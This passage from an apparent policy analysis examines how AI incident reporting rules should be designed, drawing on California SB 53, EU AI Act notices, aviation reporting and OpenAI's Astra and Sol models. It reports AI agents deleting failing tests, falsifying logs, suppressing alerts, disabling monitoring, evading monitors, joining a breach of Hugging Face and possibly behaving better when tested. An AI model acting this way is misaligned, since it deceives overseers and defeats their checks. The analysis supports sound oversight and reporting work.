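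A count that includes precautionary takeovers depends on what each company tells its drivers. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 test miles, and each company's cars fail five times. The first tells drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, which adds 95 takeovers. The second tells them to wait for a clear problem, which adds five. The first company reports a disengagement every 1,000 miles and the second reports one every 10,000. A ranking based on these rates would make the second company's cars look ten times better, though they fail just as often and its drivers may be taking more risks.

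Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, but the counts also left out driving under deployment permits, for which the California DMV did not require disengagement reports. A company that moved its most reliable cars from testing to deployment would therefore have looked worse, because only its less reliable cars would still have been counted.

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The rules replace disengagement reports with reports of a narrower event, in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. They also add reports of hard braking, immobilized vehicles and miles traveled, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations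 Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The department can also request information about particular incidents. Comparisons between companies will still need care because, as Inside Global Tech notes, reporting duties vary with the type of permit.

The old rule counted what drivers did more than what the cars did. An AI law that counted every time an engineer stopped an agent would have the same flaw. A developer's decision to pause a model because of its conduct can be a good reason to require a report, but the number of pauses would be a poor basis for ranking companies.

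Narrowing the trigger loses useful information, since some precautionary takeovers probably prevented crashes. Hard-braking data may recover part of it, because a car can record hard braking without anyone judging whether the system failed. For an AI agent, a developer could count blocked attempts to reach a forbidden server or switch off a required check, and report them per run instead of per mile.

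### When repeated events count as one incident

Suppose a developer changes one line in an agent's standing instructions, and the agent then deletes failing tests in 3,000 runs. Counting 3,000 incidents would exaggerate how many things went wrong, but reporting one incident without the number of runs would hide how far the problem spread. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases as an open problem, along with how to count one model's harm when it is spread across many people or deployments.

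A workable rule would group events by their cause and require the developer to give the count:

Occurrences belong to one incident if the same model, or models derived from it, engaged in the same kind of conduct against the same safeguard for what appears to be the same reason. The report must give the number of occurrences and the number of runs in which they could have happened. The developer must file a new report if the conduct continues after a fix, appears in an unrelated model, causes a more serious kind of harm, or occurs at least 20 times in a month and at twice its previous rate per run.

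The last sentence of this rule includes a minimum because small counts are more likely to double by chance. If a type of conduct normally occurs twice a month and the occurrences are independent, there is a 14% chance of four or more in a given month. If it normally occurs ten times a month, the chance of 20 or more is below 1%.

Repetition after a fix is important even at a low rate, because it shows that the developer misunderstood the cause or that the model found another way to do the same thing. Repetition across agents can matter more than any single act. The Hugging Face breach would count as one incident under this rule, but the number of agents that joined it, about 700, is among the most important facts to report.

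Grouping also keeps one customer from dominating the statistics. If all the severe monitor-evasion cases from Transluce's most frequent user had the same cause, they would count as one incident, and the total would fall by almost half.

The phrase "for what appears to be the same reason" is the weak point, because the developer decides what the reason is and could put a new kind of deception under an old heading such as "test tampering". If the cause is unknown, the safer default is a separate report, which the developer can merge with another later.

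Several people may also report the same event. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated other sources. An authority should therefore link duplicate reports rather than delete them.

### Summaries, notices, audits and automated triage

An authority can combine four remedies, because each suits different events:

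| Event | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A new type of conduct, or a severe case of a known type | Immediate notice |
| A known type at a steady rate | Quarterly summary, with the number of runs |
| An event that the developer reviewed and did not report | Random audit |
| A flag that nobody has reviewed | Automated triage, then human review |

Periodic summaries save the most work, and the FDA already accepts them for some device malfunctions. However, conduct that becomes common just after one summary could go unnoticed until the next. The doubling rule above would prevent most of that delay. The authority should publish the list of known types itself, so that a developer cannot classify new conduct as a known type.

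Random audits work well for checking a developer's judgment about which events to report. In the illustrative calculation, reviewers confirm about 256 events a month and report 26, which leaves 230 unreported. If the developer misjudged 10% of those, an auditor who read 50 at random would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. But random audits are almost useless for checking the monitor, because only about one run in a million contains a real case that it missed. To test that, an auditor would have to plant examples of misbehavior and count how many the monitor caught.

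Automated triage reduces the developer's workload. If a second model dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real cases, reviewers would have about 109 flags to read each day instead of 1,009. But the second model would also dismiss about 13 real cases a month before any person saw them, and more if it had the same blind spots as the monitor. Reviewers should therefore read a sample of what it dismisses.

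Sidhu and colleagues note that as monitoring grows, it may become harder to keep it sensitive without producing too many alerts. They leave open whether companies should standardize triage. There is a strong case for at least some common definitions in reporting, because if each developer filters events by its own criteria, their summaries will be at least as hard to compare as disengagement reports were.

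### Many short reports or silence

An authority may reasonably prefer too many reports to too few, because it can ignore a trivial report but may never learn of an incident that nobody reported.

This is a good argument for short reports in a fixed format, which an analyst can search and count even if nobody reads each one on arrival. It does little to justify forwarding every flag, because a real warning may go unread among thousands of false alarms, and the company can still claim that it told the authority.

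The authority would need far more staff to read every flag than to handle one-page notices. Suppose ten developers each send 26 notices a month. If each notice takes an hour to read and check, and 5% need a further 40 hours of investigation each, the work takes 780 hours a month, or about six full-time analysts. If the same developers forwarded all their flags, the authority would receive about 300,000 a month. Even at five minutes each, reading them would take about 190 people.

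Some of those six analysts would have to be security engineers who can compare an agent's transcript with network records. At least one would need to know enough statistics to tell a rising incident rate from growing use, and the team would need specialists on call for fields such as biology. The authority would also need secure storage and the power to demand the underlying logs, because a one-page notice will rarely contain enough detail to establish what happened.

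California will have to make these choices soon. Singer and colleagues, one of whom now works at the Office of Emergency Services, list how to triage incident information among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. In September the governor asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Recommendations in November would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

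A wider definition and a shorter deadline would both increase the number of reports. With 48 hours, a developer may have time to review an event once, but not to review it again or trace several events to one flaw, so more of its notices would be false alarms or duplicates. A two-stage report would help, because the developer could send a short notice within 48 hours, then withdraw it or group it with related notices in its later findings. The office would still need enough staff to read the notices as they arrive.

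## Keeping developers willing to look for misbehavior

A short deadline and a well-staffed office help only if developers keep looking for misbehavior. The state deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident or reasonably believes that one has occurred, so a developer can avoid having to report by switching off a monitor or leaving a strange log unexplained. A developer can also describe a finding vaguely, for example by writing "logging irregularity" when an agent has falsified its log.

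This problem is smaller for harm triggers because people outside the developer usually witness the harm. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But if a model falsifies its log while tidying code on its developer's servers, only the developer can find out.

### A simple model of the decision to investigate

Suppose an engineer notices that an agent's log doesn't match the network record. A company that considers only its own costs will investigate if

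V > C + p × R

Here V is the expected value to the company of fixing whatever the inquiry finds, C is the cost of the inquiry, p is the chance that the finding is reportable, and R is the cost of reporting it, including legal fees, bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let V be $200,000, C $50,000, p 30% and R $1 million:

| Rule | Reasons to investigate | Costs of investigating | Decision |
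|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting duty | $200,000 | $50,000 | Investigate |
| Duty to report discoveries | $200,000 | $50,000 + $300,000 | Ignore |
| The same, plus a monitoring duty that nobody enforces | $200,000 | $10,000 + $300,000 | Ignore |
| Reporting duty, plus a 20% chance of a $1 million fine for not looking | $200,000 + $200,000 | $50,000 + $300,000 | Investigate |
| Reporting duty, plus protection that cuts R to $300,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 + $90,000 | Investigate |

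A monitoring duty reveals more mismatches and makes each inquiry cheaper, because the company already has the records. But labor isn't the main cost in this example, so the company still ignores the mismatch. The fine changes the decision only if the company thinks it has at least a 15% chance of paying it. Protection works once it lowers the cost of reporting below $500,000.

A heavier penalty for concealing a known event can leave more flaws unfixed. Without it, a company might investigate, fix the flaw and tell nobody. If the penalty makes that too risky, the company may choose not to investigate and so never find the flaw. Laws therefore need to penalize failing to investigate as well as failing to report.

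### Evidence that reporting duties discourage inquiry

Economists have studied the same problem in consumer products. In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), Polinsky and Shavell show that companies may learn more about their products' dangers under voluntary disclosure, because they can stay silent about bad results. In their model, this effect disappears if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless. The result is theoretical, and victims of AI misbehavior would often struggle to prove who harmed them.

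In accounting, a legal duty to look for problems has not produced full reporting, and companies that reported problems seem to have fared worse. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US public companies to assess their financial controls every year and report serious weaknesses. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of such weaknesses, and found that only a minority had reported them at the time. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) found that lawsuits and management turnover were more likely after a correction if the company had reported its weaknesses beforehand.

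There is also evidence that companies keep looking for problems when they have a duty to report them. Chemical companies kept gathering evidence of risk after their reporting duty began in 1977, although many failed to report it. That is why they could hand over thousands of old studies in the 1991 audit program. The US medical device rule requires manufacturers to investigate each reportable event as well as report it, and they still file very large numbers of reports.

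This evidence suggests that a reporting duty is more likely to suppress reports than to stop companies from investigating altogether, at least where they have other reasons to run tests. However, none of it measures how AI developers would respond.

### Protected reporting in aviation

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is the best-known attempt to make reporting less risky for the people who do it. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

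The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over handling the reports in 1976.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes the lessons and sends out alerts about hazards. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it waives the fine or suspension on four conditions:

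- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it.

The FAA can still record the violation. NASA has received more than two million reports, but it warns that they can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

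A 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for what they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers had presumably been seeing most of these events already, so the increase is stronger evidence of greater willingness to report than of greater willingness to look.

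The NASA model would transfer only partly to AI. It protects individuals who fear losing their licenses, whereas an AI reporting duty falls on a company that fears lawsuits and bad publicity. Anonymity is also harder to preserve, because few companies could have run 1,200 agents in one hacking test, while thousands of pilots could have flown a badly executed approach. A neutral body that accepts reports would still help an engineer whose managers don't want to file one.

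Protection can also attract reports of minor problems rather than serious ones. The EPA reduces fines for companies that discover their own environmental violations and promptly disclose and correct them. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared these disclosures with violations found through the agency's own enforcement and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor.

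### Duties that reward weak risk assessments

Arnold and Llerena identify a related problem with reporting duties that depend on a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessment, a company can reduce what it has to report by assessing less rigorously or not at all.

California's SB 53 has a version of this problem. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, large frontier developers confidentially submit summaries of "any assessments" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, so a thorough assessment gives a company more to submit than a superficial one. The law limits this somewhat by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use. But each company writes its own framework, so it largely decides how rigorous its assessments must be.

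Minimum requirements could specify which models a company tests, how often, and with what access to tools. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument from METR and other evaluators that regular reports avoid the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. A quarterly report would also be due whether or not the company had found anything.

### OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the proposed requirement goes beyond reporting, and that OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

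The scope was narrow, covering conduct that, according to The Next Web, "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential data. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

The Hugging Face breach fits that description. The word "could" might also cover failed attempts, which would make the proposal broader than a harm trigger. But the proposal leaves out most misbehavior that only the developer can see. The falsified log involves no third party, and neither does a model that sabotages its developer's safety research or copies its own weights. Read literally, the proposal would also exclude an agent that erased a hospital's backups without reading them, because the agent compromised no confidential information.

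The published description does not specify how good the monitoring must be or what penalty a company would face for missing something. Without these details, the proposal resembles the third row of the table above, where a company has a duty to monitor but still gains by ignoring what it sees.

OpenAI reported that its new safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such burdens could create a "moat" that protects established companies from smaller competitors, though he added that the protections might also be necessary. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold would address much of this objection, and SB 53 already uses a revenue threshold for several duties.

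The proposal had not become law by 18 November. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's post, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Politico had doubted that there was enough time to pass the proposal. OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor its models in training if the amendment failed.

A broader proposal has since replaced it on the agenda. The governor's November recommendations would require independent testing through "all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

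### What confidentiality can and cannot protect

Keeping reports confidential limits the bad publicity they can cause. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, along with summaries of internal risk assessments and reports from whistleblowing employees. But SB 53 has no rule like aviation's against using reports in enforcement, so a company's lawyers may still see a report as evidence against the company.

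California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach, will probably strengthen that concern. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI would not have had this finding to disclose if it had not looked for misbehavior.

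But California's suit against OpenAI also targets nondisclosure and inadequate monitoring. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants a court to order changes, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says these would include monitoring systems. If the state wins on those points, developers who ignore warning signs will face greater legal risk.

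The fines alone may have little effect. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so 80 incidents counted as one violation each would cost them $400,000 in total. A court could count violations differently, and the state also seeks any profits from the alleged misconduct.

If reports stay secret, other developers may not learn about flaws they need to fix. Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymize and combine reports, while allowing officials to warn vulnerable companies. This is a better compromise than a blanket exemption, even though competitors may sometimes guess which company's report led to a warning.

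### Whistleblowers and outside evaluators

An employee can disclose a company's decision not to look for misbehavior even if nobody has found any. For example, a manager might tell an engineer to stop comparing logs because the results might be reportable. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers certain safety staff who reasonably believe that their company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The manager's instruction may not break the law or pose such a danger. If the law required the comparison, the engineer could report a clear violation, so a monitoring duty would make whistleblower protection more useful.

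Another weakness is that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. According to CalMatters, the November recommendations would add contractors and former employees.

Reporting misbehavior doesn't hurt outside evaluators the way it hurts the developer, but they may depend on the developer for work. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Under the recommendations, officials could assign evaluators instead of letting companies hire them, and could revoke the licenses of evaluators that lack independence.

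Evaluators also need access to the right records, but the Hugging Face investigators had only limited data. Under US law, a home seller must disclose any lead paint they know about but need not test for it, so the buyer normally gets ten days to arrange an inspection. An AI law could likewise give an assigned evaluator the right to plant test cases in a developer's monitoring system and inspect a random sample of its logs.

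In September, California enacted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law changes SB 53's definition of an incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticized SB 53 for relying on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to reveal violations.

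### The reasons developers already have to look

The model above may exaggerate the problem, because developers have strong reasons of their own to find misbehavior. Customers will not trust an agent that lies about its work, and an agent that attacks its developer's network can stop research for weeks. If fixing the flaw were worth $500,000 to the company instead of $200,000, it would investigate despite the reporting duty.

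Their conduct partly supports this. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face breach and published their findings. It has also promised to invest "significantly more" in intervening on misaligned behavior, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). There is no public evidence that OpenAI's staff let the June test run continue to avoid a report, and haste or misjudgment would explain it just as well.

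This argument is strong for flaws that annoy customers or threaten the company's own systems. It is weaker for rare misbehavior that leaves the product working and would mainly hurt outsiders, because the company gains little from fixing it. Those are also the flaws an authority is least likely to hear about from anyone else. A monitoring duty would cost little where companies already look, so a drafter could add one along these lines:

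> (a) A developer must record a frontier model's actions in a log that the model cannot alter, regularly compare it with the model's own log, and investigate any mismatch. Failure to do so is a violation whether or not the model misbehaved. (b) The authority may not use a timely and complete report to penalize the developer for the event it describes, unless somebody suffered serious harm, the developer acted deliberately, or the developer had left a known flaw unrepaired. The authority may still use facts that it learns independently.

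Paragraph (b) would probably have protected OpenAI if it had reported the agent that reached the internet in late May. It probably would not have protected OpenAI for a report about the July breach, because OpenAI's staff had already seen agents passing messages through the same service in June.

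## Using capability notices instead of incident triggers

A duty to monitor produces a report only after a model has misbehaved. A capability trigger requires a notice even if nothing has gone wrong. Several kinds of notice already exist:

| Notice | Recipient | Timing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it | Yes |
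| Model report under the EU code of practice | AI Office | Before the model goes on the EU market | Only as a voluntary commitment by signatories |
| California's summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Yes, for large frontier developers |
| Threshold in a developer's own framework | Whoever the developer chooses | When the developer decides | Voluntary, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under it |

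### The EU's compute notice and model reports

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires notice within two weeks after the condition is met or "it becomes known that it will be met". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that the second case is included because companies plan training and allocate computing power well in advance. A company that reserves enough chips in March to pass the threshold in a run ending in September may therefore have to give notice in spring, before the model exists.

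The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and it must publish a list of the models in the category.

An Article 52 notice reveals little about what a model can do. Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) provide more in their model reports, which describe the model's capabilities and tendencies, how the company intends it to behave, and why the company considers the risks acceptable. The reports also list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and an official could compare those conditions with later incidents.

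Signatories also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. These forecasts can give the AI Office earlier warning than a model report, which isn't due until a model is about to go on the market. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so it would not have needed a model report.

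### California's summaries of internal use

SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large frontier developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, through its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. A California Legislature analysis lists the switch to confidential summaries among the late changes.

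Companies file the summaries on a regular schedule, rather than when a capability reaches a set threshold. If a company discovers a dangerous capability the day after it files, the next regular summary may be three months away. The law calls for written updates "as appropriate" but doesn't specify what would make one necessary.

The California Legislature expects incident reports to help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge", according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). But a new capability alone is not a critical safety incident, so the law does not require prompt notice of the event the Legislature had in mind.

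### How OpenAI designated Astra

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, a model is rated Critical, the level above High, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

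On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and said it would involve government agencies in testing.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the material in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer whose browser opened a certain file.

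OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The public therefore had 27 days' notice of a possible Critical rating and two days' notice of the final one. SB 53 required neither announcement. The law required a transparency report only by the time of release, and the timing of any confidential summary depended on OpenAI's schedule.

### What a notice can provide before an incident

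The Astra announcement gave governments time to arrange tests and warn the operators of vulnerable systems. Nobody had to establish that Astra had deceived anyone, or why. The announcement came while the model was still in the laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that a misaligned model with advanced hacking skills could already cause harm at that stage.

These advantages depend on where the threshold is set. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, as High rather than Critical. If the law had required notice only at Critical, OpenAI would not have had to file one for Sol before the breach. A threshold at High would have required a notice as early as February, when OpenAI released its first High model, but officials would then have had to decide which of several High models deserved attention.

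### Capability is not misalignment

In *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the law firm BCLP distinguishes a model's capabilities, such as being able to evade human oversight, from its propensities, such as misalignment with human intent. Most thresholds measure only capabilities. For example, the second of three loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so", regardless of how often it tries.

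OpenAI's tests suggest that a more capable model can misbehave less. The company gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did. But OpenAI modeled the test on the Hugging Face breach, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of misconduct. A model might also have recognized the test and behaved better than it would in ordinary work.

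### Thresholds age and tests miss things

A compute threshold can become too broad. The European Commission has said the EU's systemic-risk category covers models from a handful of companies. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years.

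The threshold can also become too narrow. Suppose that each year, better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability. A model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations today would need 0.75 × 10^26 in two years, which is below California's threshold, although it would be just as dangerous. Capability tests can also become outdated. Once a model scores 100%, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the test cannot show whether the next model is better.

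Tests can also understate what a model can do. If a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts, a test with 10 independent attempts has about a 60% chance of showing no success (0.95^10). An attacker who tries 100 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is a sensible rule, but the company still decides what it can rule out, using a "holistic judgment" that an outsider would find hard to check.

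### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI twice in 2026 of breaking its own published commitments and therefore SB 53.

The February complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behavior at that level, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026).

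OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It judged from indirect tests and expert opinion that this model could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

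The September complaint concerned the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU code. The framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, loss of control, and weapons, including biological and nuclear weapons. Its approach to manipulation is less developed. According to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), the Midas Project found no published tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra and no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices fit legal requirements.

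The complaint about missing tiers is weaker than the one about loss of control. OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and its highest cyber tier has almost the same wording as Critical, so the Astra designation conveyed much the same information. On loss of control, OpenAI writes in the framework that it currently estimates the risk's severity and probability. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, and their results, when it releases a new frontier model. OpenAI could answer that its published alignment tests cover loss of control, but those tests do not clearly provide the estimate described in the framework.

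These allegations come from an advocacy group and do not establish a violation. But in the February case, OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the model against it, and clarified the disputed wording in the safety report for that same model. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* makes the broader criticism that companies write the standards by which they are judged. Publication at least allowed an outsider to compare OpenAI's conduct with its commitments.

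A regulator could not simply take over the judging. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that metrics for loss of control and a system of certified assessors do not yet exist.

### Two invented models

Suppose one company has a highly capable model that almost always follows its instructions, and another has a weaker model that often falsifies its logs. The numbers are invented:

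| | Capable, well-behaved model | Weaker, deceptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^25 operations |
| Serious misbehavior in 10 million runs | 1 case | 10,000 cases |
| Average damage per case | $1 million | $100 |
| Expected damage | $1 million | $1 million |
| What a capability notice reveals | It can break into well-protected systems | Nothing, because it is below the capability threshold |
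| What a broad behavior trigger reveals | Almost nothing | It repeatedly falsifies its logs |

The two models have the same expected damage, but an authority that relied on capability notices would not learn about the false logs. With a behavior trigger instead, it would not learn how much damage the capable model could do if somebody stole it or if it misbehaved even once.

Existing laws would not distinguish the two models either. Both models exceed 10^25 operations, so an Article 52 notice would be due for each, but it would not show that one of them deceives its developer. California's deception clause would cover neither, because the capable model has not deceived anyone and the deceptive one is below 10^26 operations.

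The more serious gap concerns the deceptive model's successor. If the developer trains a new model that misbehaves as often but has the capable model's skills, the expected damage rises to $10 billion (10,000 × $1 million). This estimate is crude because it assumes that more skill raises the damage from every kind of misbehavior, but it shows why an authority would want to know about deception in a weak model before the developer builds a stronger one.

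### Using a notice to lower the threshold for incident reports

A law could combine the two designs by requiring less serious events to be reported once a model is known to be dangerous:

> (a) A developer must notify the authority within two weeks of concluding that a model has reached a listed capability level, or that it cannot rule this out, whether or not it plans to release the model. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations counts as having reached the level unless the developer shows otherwise. (b) Once a model counts as having reached the level, the developer must report within 72 hours any reasonable grounds to suspect that the model hid its conduct from staff or monitoring. The report need not assess catastrophic risk. (c) For other models, the developer must include such conduct in a quarterly summary, or report it within 72 hours if it caused serious harm. (d) A notice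 under (a) must list any such conduct by earlier models that the developer trained with similar methods.

Suspected concealment is enough under (b). California's deception clause requires a finding of risk, but (b) does not, because a model at this capability level is already known to be capable of serious damage. The lower threshold applies even if the developer sends its notice late.

The presumption in (a) adapts the one in the EU's rules. It gives developers less reason to test weakly, because an untested model above the compute threshold stays under the stricter reporting rule. The authority would have to update the compute threshold and the list of capabilities as models change.

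In the example of the invented models, the capable model's developer would have to report a single suspicious log within 72 hours. The deceptive model's developer would report its 10,000 cases as a count in quarterly summaries, which keeps the number of urgent reports manageable. When that developer later notified the authority about a more capable successor, it would have to mention the false logs in the notice.

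For Astra, the stricter rule would have applied by 6 August, four weeks before release. For Sol, the result would have depended on which level the authority listed. If it had listed only Critical, OpenAI could have used Sol's High rating to rebut the presumption, and any concealment by Sol that caused no serious harm would have gone into a quarterly summary. The authority would therefore have to list a level closer to High for the rule to give early warning of a breach like the one at Hugging Face.
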